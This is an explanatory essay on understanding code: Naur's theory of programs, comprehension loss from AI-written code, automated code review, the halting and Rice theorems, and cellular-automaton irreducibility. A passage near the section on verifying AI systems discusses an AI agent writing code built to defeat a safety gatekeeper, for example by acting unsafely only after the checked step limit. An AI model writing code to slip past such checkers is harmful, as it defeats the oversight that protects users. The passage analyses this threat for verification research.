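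Naur based this on two cases. In the first, group A had written a good compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a particular computer. Group B wanted to extend the programming language slightly and write a compiler for a different computer. Group A gave them annotated code, written discussions of the design and personal advice. When group B proposed ways to add the extensions, group A saw at once that several major proposals didn't use facilities the compiler already had, though the documentation discussed them at length. Group B had instead planned patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. Group A suggested simple solutions that fitted the design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that additions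 had made it useless.

The second case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time for years, starting when it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. Programmers at the sites using the system had its documentation and full guidance from the producer, but still regularly had problems. The first group traced these to a poor understanding of the documentation and cleared them up easily.

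To explain this, Naur argued that fitting a new demand into a program depends on seeing how it resembles what the program already does. He thought no list of criteria could capture this resemblance, just as none could capture the resemblance between two faces or two tunes. The theory therefore can't be written down, and newcomers have to learn it by working alongside people who have it. Naur considered a program dead once its team breaks up, even if it continues to run and produce useful results. He called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and advised a new team to throw the old code away and solve the problem afresh.

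The cases support less than this. They are good evidence that extensive documentation can fail to convey a design, even to motivated readers, but they don't show that better documentation would have failed too. They are also just two stories, from Naur's own experience or that of people he knew, and group B did end up with the compiler it wanted.

Naur seems to use "strictly impossible" only for recovering the original theory, since he goes on to say that an attempt at revival would be costly and might produce a different one. A maintainer may not need the original. Most of what Clayton and colleagues needed to know about their short Fortran program could come from a mathematics textbook, and somebody could probably maintain it without knowing the purpose of every line. Naur's claim is most convincing when the missing knowledge is a reason that nobody recorded, such as why some values on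 Ariane 5 were left unprotected.

Naur said that only people can have the theory of a program, because rules can't express it. But computers have learned from examples to recognise faces very well, without anyone writing down the criteria. So the lack of explicit rules is no longer a good reason to think that AI agents can't have such a theory. An agent that can read a whole module in seconds might build a useful one each time somebody needs it.

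However, such an agent starts in group B's position or a worse one, because group B could ask questions. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said he sometimes has to ask a developer why code is the way it is, "but the model has no way to ask". Some teams write down recurring pitfalls and project conventions for agents to read, and others make agents stop and consult a person when they lack information. In the survey, 84% of respondents rated each practice effective. Both practices need a person who knows the answer, or who knew it when writing it down.

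### Code written by AI

Writing code by hand usually gives people at least a partial understanding of it, and they can skip that step by asking an AI system for the code. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses Naur's idea to describe what a team may lose as a result. Programmers have long used the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey distinguishes it from cognitive debt and intent debt, both of which can be high even when the code is clean. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its own software, and intent debt is the lack of any written record of the software's goals, its constraints, and the reasons behind its design.

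Storey's example is a student team on an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places, and the students blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, nobody could explain some of the design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey accepts that no single person ever needed to understand a whole system, and that developers have always copied code they didn't fully grasp. She thinks AI has changed how fast the gap in understanding can grow and how hard it is to notice.

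The experiment by Oertel and colleagues, from November 2026, measured this gap for individual programmers. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each of the three small tasks required a single Java function, to remove the final line break from a piece of text, calculate grades or calculate invoices. Each participant did one task alone and another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of the third. Participants did not know that the study was about comprehension until this stage was over. The experimenters then put deliberate errors into the code, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and asked participants to find them. Each participant's own two programs contained four errors, and a program they had never seen contained five.

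| Code | Errors found | Average time on the task | Estimated time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The last column comes from a statistical model that allows for differences in experience and skill, among other things. Participants clearly understood the chatbot code much better than code they had never seen. They needed about 22% less time per error in their own code than in the chatbot code, but this gap is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 38%. Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot code, and this kind of memory would probably fade within weeks.

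On tasks this small, the chatbot seems worth using. It saved about ten minutes of programming, and participants then spent only half a minute longer looking for errors, though they also missed more of them. One participant described his approach to checking as "tests pass, zap, done". In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, participants who kept more of the chatbot's lines and pasted more of the task description into their requests were slower to find errors.

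It is unclear how far this applies to professional work in late 2026. The chatbot ran a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, and when the researchers gave it only the description of the grading task, its first answer was wrong in all ten trials. Participants therefore often had to repair its code, which may have taught them something. The researchers used much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5, to build the experiment's software. Agents may leave people with less understanding than chatbots do. Oertel and colleagues mention an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built websites, and those who used a coding agent did substantially worse than chatbot users on questions about their own code. But they also mention one by Alakmeh and colleagues, with 21 participants, that found no major difference in comprehension between people who worked with and without AI.

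Storey's concern is with teams working over months, and none of these experiments followed a team for that long. The evidence on such teams is mainly accounts by practitioners. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) analyses 76 of these accounts, mostly blog posts and articles by developers. Many of the writers say that a lack of understanding goes unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass, until somebody has to change or explain the code. One describes a ten-minute fix that became a four-hour investigation because nobody understood the system. Their remedies include making changes small enough to review properly, recording the reasons for decisions and refusing to accept code that its author can't explain. One proposal is an agent that quizzes developers about generated code and blocks the change until they can answer.

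These accounts show what some developers are experiencing, but not how common it is, as Tavantzis and colleagues acknowledge. Their main search required a phrase such as "cognitive debt" or "lack of understanding", so it was unlikely to find teams that use AI heavily without trouble. The number of accounts peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey published a widely read post about cognitive debt.

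Lyu and colleagues' interviewees had often expected the problem. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people have begun to give up reading them. Another said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code", but felt unable to stop. Some teams now hand maintenance back to the AI. 54% of survey respondents rated this effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices. Others propose to keep only the specifications and tests and have AI regenerate the code when necessary, which 67% rated effective.

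Regenerating code resembles Naur's advice to discard a dead program and start again. But he recommended this because the new team would build its own theory of the program by rewriting it, and if an agent does the rewriting, the team may learn very little. Hyrum's law is also a problem, because a regenerated program could pass every test and still differ from the old one in some behaviour that users rely on but nobody thought to specify.

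### Whether somebody has to read every line

Developers who are less worried say that careful reading never made software reliable. Rašić (2026), in *We're all bad at writing software*, says that anyone who reads 2,000 lines of code in an afternoon will be exhausted and will almost certainly miss something. When people do produce correct software, he thinks, it is because of good practices such as exhaustive testing, not brilliance. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, argues that every change still needs some review and a person who answers for it, but that other checks can now replace reading each line, and sometimes work better. Osmani works on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and says he isn't neutral.

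Osmani cites a 2013 study in which researchers at Microsoft classified 570 comments by code reviewers and found that only 14% were about defects. The rest suggested better approaches, shared background knowledge or taught colleagues something. These counts are limited evidence about trust, because a reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, and the team still has more reason to trust the code. The study also supports Storey's worry, because if reviews mostly spread knowledge, a team that stops reading code loses one way of maintaining a shared understanding. Osmani similarly concludes that leaving review to machines is "a weaker answer than it sounds". In an earlier essay, *Agentic Code Review*, he says that teams used to learn how their systems fitted together as a side effect of reading one another's changes.

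Automated review has better support as a way of finding bugs. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced it. Osmani also reports a retrospective analysis, which found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website claude.ai. People looking directly at the change had missed most of those bugs.

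According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and the development team says that nobody has a complete mental model of it. Nobody has a complete mental model of any large codebase, but the team's goal for code review is more unusual. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) say that they aim for the least human review time that doesn't lead to more incidents or more changes that have to be undone. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, they call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

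*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that from June to September 2026 the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would have risen by a fifth, which is a good result for twice as many changes. But the revert count includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, and four months is a short time for cognitive debt to show up.

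paddo's main objection is that Claude both writes the code and reviews it. In his own logs, a second AI model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one developer's records, and he may have asked for a second opinion mostly on difficult changes. Still, the principle is sound. Ariane 5's standby navigation unit was no help, because it ran the same software as the active one. An author and a reviewer based on the same model may have the same blind spots.

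Osmani thinks that how quickly an industry can stop reading its code depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read, and to undo failures that the checks miss. A website team can often reverse a bad change within minutes, before anybody understands what went wrong. But if the fault has already corrupted customers' records, reversing the change may not be enough. Somebody then has to work out what the code did, which may mean reading it for the first time during the emergency.

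## Why is there no general method for predicting what programs do?

No tool can correctly predict what every program will do, however fast the computer or clever the programmers. If one could, nobody would have to read unfamiliar code in an emergency. The proof takes only a few lines. It doesn't show that some programs are beyond anyone's understanding, or that nobody can ever verify software, though people often draw conclusions like these from it.

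### The halting theorem

The simplest question about a program is whether it eventually halts, and the simplest case is a program that takes no input. Suppose a function `halts` takes any such program and returns `True` if it halts and `False` if it runs forever. We can then write the following program, in Python-style pseudocode.

```python
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        while True:
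            pass
    return
```

The loop `while True: pass` runs forever. `contrary` uses `halts` to predict whether it will itself halt, then does the opposite. If the prediction is `True`, `contrary` enters the loop and never halts. If it is `False`, `contrary` skips the loop and halts. The prediction is wrong in both cases. The only other possibility is that `halts` never finishes when it is run on `contrary`, and so gives no answer.

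This proves the halting theorem, which says that no program can correctly answer, for every program it is given, whether that program halts. The proof assumes nothing about how `halts` works, so it applies equally to a ten-line script and to an AI system that fills a data centre. Turing's 1936 paper contained the essential idea, though it dealt with machines that print digits. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965) published a version much like the one above in a letter to *The Computer Journal* headed "An impossible program", because he had never seen a proof in print. He recalled that Turing had told him one in a railway carriage in 1953, but that he had promptly forgotten the details.

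`contrary` can examine its own code because Python functions can refer to themselves by name. A program in any general-purpose language can also contain a copy of its own text. In a lecture on computational complexity, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates this with the English instruction "Print the following twice, the second time in quotes." If the instruction is followed by a copy of itself in quotation marks, anyone who obeys it will reproduce the entire text.

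Programs that don't refer to themselves can also be impossible to predict in general. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) describes a C program that takes a polynomial equation, tries every combination of whole numbers in turn, and halts if it finds a solution. Given $x^2-2y^2-1=0$, it soon halts. Given $2x-4y-1=0$, it runs forever, because the left side is always odd. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no general method can determine whether such an equation has a whole-number solution. So no analyser can predict, for every equation, whether this program will halt.

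If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm this. But no method can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. If one existed, we could run it alongside any program and eventually learn whether that program halts, which no general method can determine.

### Rice's theorem

The same difficulty affects nearly every other question about a program's results. Rice (1953) proved this in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. His theorem, as programmers now usually state it, concerns properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For any non-trivial property of this kind, no analyser can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

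"Always returns 0" and "returns the largest number in any list" are both properties of what a program computes. "Has fewer than 100 lines", which anyone can check by counting, is not, because two programs of different lengths can compute the same thing.

The proof turns an analyser for the property into one for halting. Suppose `always_zero` can tell whether any function returns 0 for every input. Given a program `p` that takes no input, write this function:

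```python
def test(x):
    p()
    return 0
```

If `p` halts, `test` then returns 0, whatever `x` is. If `p` runs forever, `test` never returns, so it doesn't always return 0. Running `always_zero` on `test` would therefore determine whether `p` halts, for any `p`, which the halting theorem rules out. `test` itself never has to run, because `always_zero` only examines its code.

To extend the argument to another property, we replace the last line with code that computes something with that property. This works as long as a program that never returns anything lacks the property. If such a program has it, we apply the argument to the opposite property instead, because an analyser for either one would also decide the other.

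### Which comes first, the analyser or the program?

Both proofs start with an analyser and then find a program on which it fails. Popular accounts often reverse the order and conclude that some program defeats every analyser. With $A$ for an analyser and $P$ for a program that takes no input, the two claims are:

$$\forall A\ \exists P:\ A\text{ fails on }P \qquad \text{(true)}$$

$$\exists P\ \forall A:\ A\text{ fails on }P \qquad \text{(false)}$$

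Every analyser fails on some program, but no single program makes every analyser fail. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but there is no largest whole number.

For any single program, some analyser gives the right answer about whether it halts. One simple analyser could return "it halts" for every program, and another could return "it does not". Every program either halts or doesn't, so one of the two is right about it. One of them is right about the short function `meet`, even if we don't know which, because whether `meet` halts was still an open question in 2025.

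Neither analyser would help anybody understand `meet`. Understanding it requires a reason to trust one answer over the other, such as a proof, and whether a proof exists in a given system of axioms is a separate question. But the halting theorem doesn't imply that `meet`, or any other individual program, is impossible to understand.

The program on which an analyser fails may be very easy to understand. If `halts` always returns `False`, for example, then `contrary` skips its loop and stops at once. We could correct the analyser by adding an exception for this program, but the corrected analyser would fail on a new `contrary` built from it. Each exception would be easy to add, but we would never finish adding them.

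The halting theorem depends on there being infinitely many programs. For any finite collection, some analyser correctly predicts which programs halt, because it could look up the answers in a table. For example, there are 20,736 two-state, two-symbol Turing machines, if we count every way to fill in the rule table. Any of them that halts from a blank tape does so within six steps, so running each for six steps shows which ones halt.

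A program that takes inputs has a separate run for each one, and no analyser is right about all the runs of the equation-solving program. For any one equation, though, the answer is either yes or no, so one of the two simple analysers gives the right answer.

Right after describing his result in plain language, Rice noted its limits: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Zhang (2026) makes a similar point about cryptography in *What AI Cannot Solve*. A cipher needs particular problems that attackers can't solve, so choosing a type of problem that has no general solution isn't enough to make it secure.

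People can sometimes determine whether a program halts when a given AI system can't. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider AI systems that never make false claims and that people trust to be accurate. For any such system, they construct a program that provably halts, although the system can't determine that it does. People who rely on the system's accuracy can follow the proof. A different system could follow it too, so the result doesn't show that people are better than machines in general.

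### Answers within a time limit

We can always find out whether a program halts within $N$ steps by running it for $N$ steps. An analyser that examines the code can sometimes be much faster. For example, if a loop counts to a trillion and then stops, we can estimate how long it will take without running it. But no analyser can always be right and always be much faster than running the program.

Suppose `quick` takes a program and a number $N$, and always decides within $N/2$ steps whether the program halts within $N$ steps. Choose a large $N$ and write:

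```python
def contrary_within():
    if quick(contrary_within, N):
        for i in range(N):
            pass
    return
```

When `quick` returns its answer, about half of the time limit remains. If the answer is `True`, the program runs for another $N$ steps and misses the limit. If the answer is `False`, it stops immediately and meets the limit. Either way, `quick` is wrong, so an analyser that is always right must use most of the $N$ steps on the program built from it.

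This is the idea behind the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in *On the computational complexity of algorithms* (1965). It implies that some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in substantially less. Aaronson's example is the problem of determining whether a program halts within $n^{2.5}$ steps, where $n$ is the size of the input. A computer can determine this in $n^3$ steps by running the program, but no method can always do so in $n^2$ steps.

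The theorem requires a gap between the two times because imitating another machine takes extra work. In the construction taught in a University of Maryland course, imitating $f(n)$ steps takes up to about $f(n)\log f(n)$ steps. A program must also be able to compute the time limit quickly enough to apply it, which is true of all the usual formulas.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that even short programs can be hard to predict. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that must decide whether programs written by an AI agent will perform a forbidden operation within a time limit. A program built to defeat a particular gatekeeper has to contain the limit, but even a trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write. Adding a few characters to a program can therefore make it much more work to check. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers with eight limits, from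 8 to 1,024 steps, each against a program built from that gatekeeper's own code. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole time allowed was ever right, and one that ran it for half the time was wrong at every limit.

The theorem shows that every analyser fails on some program, but which program depends on the analyser. It therefore doesn't show that any particular program lacks a shortcut.

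The halting theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. A computer with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ configurations, so a program that runs for more steps than that without halting must have repeated a configuration and will go round the same cycle forever. In principle we can therefore settle every case by waiting, but even one kilobyte of memory has about $10^{2466}$ possible configurations, which is far too many steps to wait for. Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs no checker that is always right can avoid a wait of roughly this order, and that such a checker needs at least about as much memory as the programs it checks.

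### What real analysers do

Programmers use analysers every day, because a tool can be useful without being right about every program. The easiest compromise is to let it return "don't know". An analyser that checks for a property is sound if every guarantee it gives is correct, and complete if it gives the guarantee to every program that has the property. For a property covered by Rice's theorem, an analyser that always finishes can't be both. An analyser that never gives a guarantee is sound but useless, so designers of sound analysers try to make "don't know" rare on the code people write.

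Many tools present "don't know" as a warning. Take this function, where `n` is a whole number:

```python
def share(n):
    return 100 / (n*n - n + 1)
```

It never divides by zero, because $n^2-n$ equals $n(n-1)$, which is never negative for whole numbers. An analyser that records only whether each value is positive, negative or zero can establish that `n*n` isn't negative, but it can't determine the sign after `n` is subtracted. It therefore has to warn of a possible division by zero, which is a false alarm. A more precise analyser would avoid this false alarm, but it would need more computation and would still raise false alarms about other code.

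An analyser can instead report an error only when it finds an input that causes one, which avoids false alarms but misses some errors. Which kind of mistake is worse depends on the job. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) recommends catching every possible error in critical software, even if this means more false alarms. But *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) warns that developers may overlook a real security flaw when there are too many false alarms. Some tools are deliberately "soundy", a term that *Software is infrastructure* (2025) uses for analyses that are mostly sound. These tools typically make exceptions for language features that are especially hard to analyse.

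Designers can also restrict which programs people may write or run. Many programming languages have a type system, which rejects code that might, for example, try to multiply a number by a customer's name. Type systems usually reject some harmless programs as well. One example in *Software is infrastructure* is a function that applies its argument to itself. Pérez-Acle lists several other restrictions in current use:

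| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Linux's checker for small programs that extend the kernel (eBPF) | Every program it admits meets its safety rules | It rejects some safe programs |
| A computation budget for each transaction on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs | Every transaction stops | Longer computations can't finish |
| Proof-carrying code | Every program comes with a proof that a computer can check | Somebody has to produce the proof |
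| A monitor that blocks a forbidden operation during the run | The operation never takes place | The program may not finish its work |

Some languages allow only programs that always halt, which settles the halting question but leaves others open. For any program `p`, consider a function that takes a number `n`, runs `p` for `n` steps, and returns 1 if `p` has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This function always halts, and it returns 0 for every `n` exactly when `p` runs forever. So no analyser can tell which functions of this kind return 0 for every `n`. Rice proved a version of his theorem for a class of programs that always halt.

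The safe programs that a sound checker fails to certify can be fairly short and easy to describe. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound checker can never certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is about as long as the checker plus a fixed amount of extra code, which came to about 940 characters for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters.

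### Can anyone verify software or AI systems?

People can verify individual programs even though Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all of them. The theorem is often taken to mean that nobody can verify software, but the short proof about `largest` is a counterexample, because it covers every non-empty list of ordinary numbers. Somebody who verifies a program needs an argument about that program only, and can often write the program so that the argument is easy.

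Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a more ambitious version of this argument about AI in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper considers a verifier that could decide, for every program, whether it has a given safety property. Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that generality and lasting, verified safety are fundamentally in tension, but accepts that one fixed system may be verifiable at one moment.

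Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, start from the same theorem but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They stress that the theorem concerns arbitrary systems. Developers can instead build an unlimited number of verified systems by starting with components they have proved safe and combining them in ways that preserve safety. However, this method may leave out many safe and useful systems, and the theorem does not show how many.

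Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI system might change its own code. No algorithm can tell, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the next change, and he infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee. This doesn't follow for every property. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with an acceptable one, such as a function that forces a number to lie between 0 and 1. The output would stay acceptable however the rest of the system changed, provided the system couldn't alter the filter and a time limit ensured that some output arrived. Gumbau Mezquita would reasonably count these restrictions as a loss of generality, but the system's behaviour could still keep changing.

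Any property of a fixed-size neural network's outputs is decidable, because the network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops, so we could in principle check the property by trying every input. This is impractical even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 dots, of which there are $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that the general problem is NP-hard for simple networks, which most computer scientists take to mean that no method is fast in every case. The paper also accepts that narrower problems may be solvable. Melo and colleagues point out that a language model running in a loop as an agent may never halt, but limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable again.

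The worst cases matter more if an AI system writes code that is meant to get past a checker. They hardly mattered in Pérez-Acle's sample of 2.2 million random programs, where only 1.6% were unsafe and running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one whose status he could determine. But random programs are a poor guide to what a capable adversary would write, and an adversary could write a program that does nothing unsafe until step 129. A sound checker that rejects everything it can't certify would still keep out all unsafe programs, but it would also reject some safe ones.

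All these results also assume that someone has already defined "safe" precisely enough for a computer to check. Melo and colleagues consider that definition the main practical difficulty for their own filter.

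## When is running a program the only way to learn its result?

A loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion takes a trillion steps, but anyone who knows the formula $n(n+1)/2$ can get the total in three. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no method finds such a shortcut for every program, but it doesn't identify which everyday programs lack one. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many very simple programs have no shortcut. He called a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after $n$ steps is to carry out all $n$ steps. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) reports that he conjectured that most processes are irreducible. If a program is irreducible, an expert who reads its code can't find its result in fewer steps than a computer takes to run it.

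### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each white or black, that produces a new row at every step. The colour of a new cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so a rule is a list of eight new colours, and there are 256 possible rules. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white turns the list into a binary number, which gives the rule its name, so 01011010 is Rule 90 and 00011110 is Rule 30. Each of these two rules takes one line of Python.

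```python
def rule90(left, centre, right):
    return left ^ right

def rule30(left, centre, right):
    return left ^ (centre | right)
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 if its two inputs differ, and `|` gives 1 if at least one of them is 1. Starting from a single black cell, shown as `#`, the rules produce these rows:

```
row   Rule 90      Rule 30
0     ....#....    ....#....
1     ...#.#...    ...###...
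2     ..#...#..    ..##..#..
3     .#.#.#.#.    .##.####.
4     #.......#    ##..#...#
```

At most $2n+1$ cells in row $n$ can be black, so reaching that row by running the rule requires computing about $n^2$ cells, or about a trillion for row 1,000,000.

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Each new cell is black if exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black, that is, if their sum is odd. Each number in Pascal's triangle is likewise the sum of the two above it, and entry $k$ of row $n$ is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$. Rule 90 therefore draws Pascal's triangle with odd numbers in black and even numbers in white, leaving a white cell between neighbouring entries. Row 4 of the triangle is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, so only its two ends are black, as in the diagram.

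In 1878 the mathematician Édouard Lucas published a result which implies that $\binom{n}{k}$ is odd exactly when $n$ has a 1 in every binary position where $k$ has a 1. So we can find the colour of any cell in row 1,000,000 by comparing two 20-digit binary numbers. We can also count the row's black cells without drawing any. A million has seven 1s in binary, so $2^7=128$ of the row's two million cells are black.

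Rule 30 looks only slightly more complicated, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for it.

### A definition that simple tricks can't defeat

Wolfram's definition is too strict if taken literally. Suppose a program runs Rule 30 with the colours reversed in every row, and switches them back at the end. It gets the right answer without producing the intermediate rows of Rule 30, but nobody would call this a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye wanted a definition unaffected by such superficial changes. The definition also has to cover all values of $n$ at once, because for a single $n$ the fastest program just prints the answer. And it has to allow for constant factors in speed, since general methods can make a Turing machine twice or ten times as fast.

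Let $f(n)$ be row $n$ of an automaton, or the $n$th value of any other function on the whole numbers. The definition has four steps.

1. An enumerating machine for $f$ is a Turing machine that, given $n$, produces $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and so on up to $f(n)$, in that order. Running an automaton in the ordinary way does this.
2. An efficient enumerating machine is one that no other enumerating machine beats by more than a constant factor. Call its running time $T(n)$. For Rule 30, $T(n)$ grows as $n^2$.
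3. A machine approximates an enumerating machine if it produces intermediate results $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$, and a single fixed converter can turn each $r_i$ into $f(i)$ in a time that is small compared with $T(i)/i$, the average cost of one step.
4. The function $f$ is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes $f(n)$ for all $n$ approximates an enumerating machine in this way.

The time limit in step 3 keeps the converter from doing the main computation itself, but it is too tight. For Rule 30, $T(i)/i$ grows as $i$, and the converter needs about that long just to write down a row of $2i+1$ cells, so it has no time to switch the colours back. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) raised the limit to a constant multiple of the fastest method's average time per step, noting that a lower limit would leave no time to write the row. He also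 distinguished functions that are irreducible for every $n$ from those that are irreducible only for infinitely many $n$. For example, a function of the second kind could give rows of Rule 30 for odd $n$ and return 1 for even $n$.

If a function is irreducible in this sense, no machine can compute it faster than an efficient enumerating machine, apart from a constant factor. We can turn any machine that computes $f$ into an enumerating machine by pausing it whenever it produces an $r_i$ and using the converter to write down $f(i)$. The conversions add at most a constant multiple of the original time. Since no enumerating machine can do better than $T(n)$, the original machine can't either, apart from a constant factor.

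As Zwirn acknowledges in *Explaining Emergence* (2023), nobody has proved that any function meets the definition. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some artificial functions take a long time to compute by any method, but it doesn't show that every method must follow nearly the same path. Guessing at examples is also risky. Zwirn and Delahaye listed $2^n$, the product $1\times2\times\dots\times n$ and the $n$th prime number as candidates, along with Rules 30 and 110. But we can get $2^{100}$ by squaring $2^{50}$, skipping the powers in between, and well-known methods can compute large products and count primes without going through all the earlier values.

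### What people have proved about Rule 30

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the column below the first black cell, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Does it ever start repeating? Do black and white occur equally often in the long run? Does finding the $n$th cell always take at least about $n$ steps? All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page from a private project on the problem. Even if the answer to the last question is yes, a shortcut could still exist. Running the rule to find the $n$th cell involves about $n^2/2$ cells, so a method that took $n^{1.5}$ steps would be much faster.

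Wolfram reports that the column doesn't become periodic in its first billion cells. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an irregular process can become regular later. In Langton's ant, described by Zwirn, an ant walks on a grid of squares, turning left on white and right on black, and changing the colour of each square it leaves. On a blank grid it wanders irregularly for about 10,000 steps, then begins to repeat a 104-step pattern that carries it away in a straight line. From then on we can predict its position at any time.

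Parts of Rule 30's pattern have shortcuts. Along any diagonal parallel to the right edge, each cell copies the one before it, but with the colour flipped if either of the two cells to the right of that earlier cell is black. Those two cells lie on the next two diagonals out. If those outer diagonals repeat after some number of rows, this one repeats after the same number or twice as many. So every diagonal repeats, and we can predict cells near the edge far in advance. But the periods grow quickly with distance from the edge. The 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler. The centre cell of row $n$ lies about $n$ diagonals in.

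*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column, including the centre, ever settles permanently on one colour if the starting row has at least one black cell and only finitely many. If all the black cells start within $w$ cells of the centre, the centre can keep its first colour for at most $w+2$ rows. In Rule 90, by contrast, a white cell with a black neighbour on each side stays white forever if everything else is white. Condrey's proof uses the `|` that distinguishes the two rules. It excludes only a constant column, though, and nobody has yet ruled out that the centre eventually alternates between black and white.

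*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some very simple shortcuts. The test for Rule 90 reads binary digits one position at a time and needs almost no memory. If a device with fixed memory could find Rule 30's $n$th centre cell by reading the binary digits of $n$, lowest first, it would have to store enough about the digits already read to give the right answer for every possible continuation. There are 8,191 strings of up to 12 digits, and the paper found that they all lead to different patterns of answers within the first 131,072 cells. The device therefore needs at least 8,191 memory states. That takes only about 13 bits, and a real shortcut might use far more.

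The second prize question has a complete answer if we choose every starting cell by tossing a fair coin. Each later cell is then black with probability exactly one half, according to *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026). This is because flipping the leftmost starting cell that can affect a later cell always flips that later cell too. The paper notes that this result implies nothing about the pattern from a single black cell.

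### Rule 110 and coarser questions

Rule 110, whose answers are 01101110, is the best-understood candidate. Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation, given a starting row that encodes the program. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting it is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the size of the input. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can easily be translated into it. If a computer with many processors could predict $n$ steps of Rule 110 in time that grew only as a power of $\log n$, then similar computers could solve every problem in P in time that grew similarly slowly.

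Most experts think that some problems in P can't be sped up this way, but nobody has proved it. The result is also about arbitrary starting rows, and it doesn't rule out a single processor finding an answer in, say, $n^{1.5}$ steps instead of $n^2$. In Rule 90, by contrast, each later cell depends only on whether a known set of starting cells contains an odd number of black cells, whatever the starting row, and many processors can count them quickly.

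A less detailed question may have a shortcut even where the individual cells have no known one. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed this in 2004 by grouping neighbouring cells into blocks and looking for a rule that predicts the blocks. Rule 146, for example, makes a cell black if all three cells above it are black, if only the left one is, or if only the right one is. From most starting rows, the pattern looks irregular. We can divide the row into blocks of three and record only whether each block is entirely black. Checking the cases shows that three black cells in a row can come only from five in the row above, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. So a block is entirely black three rows later exactly when it and the blocks on both sides are entirely black now. After $3m$ rows, a block is entirely black exactly when it and its $m$ nearest blocks on each side were entirely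 black at the start.

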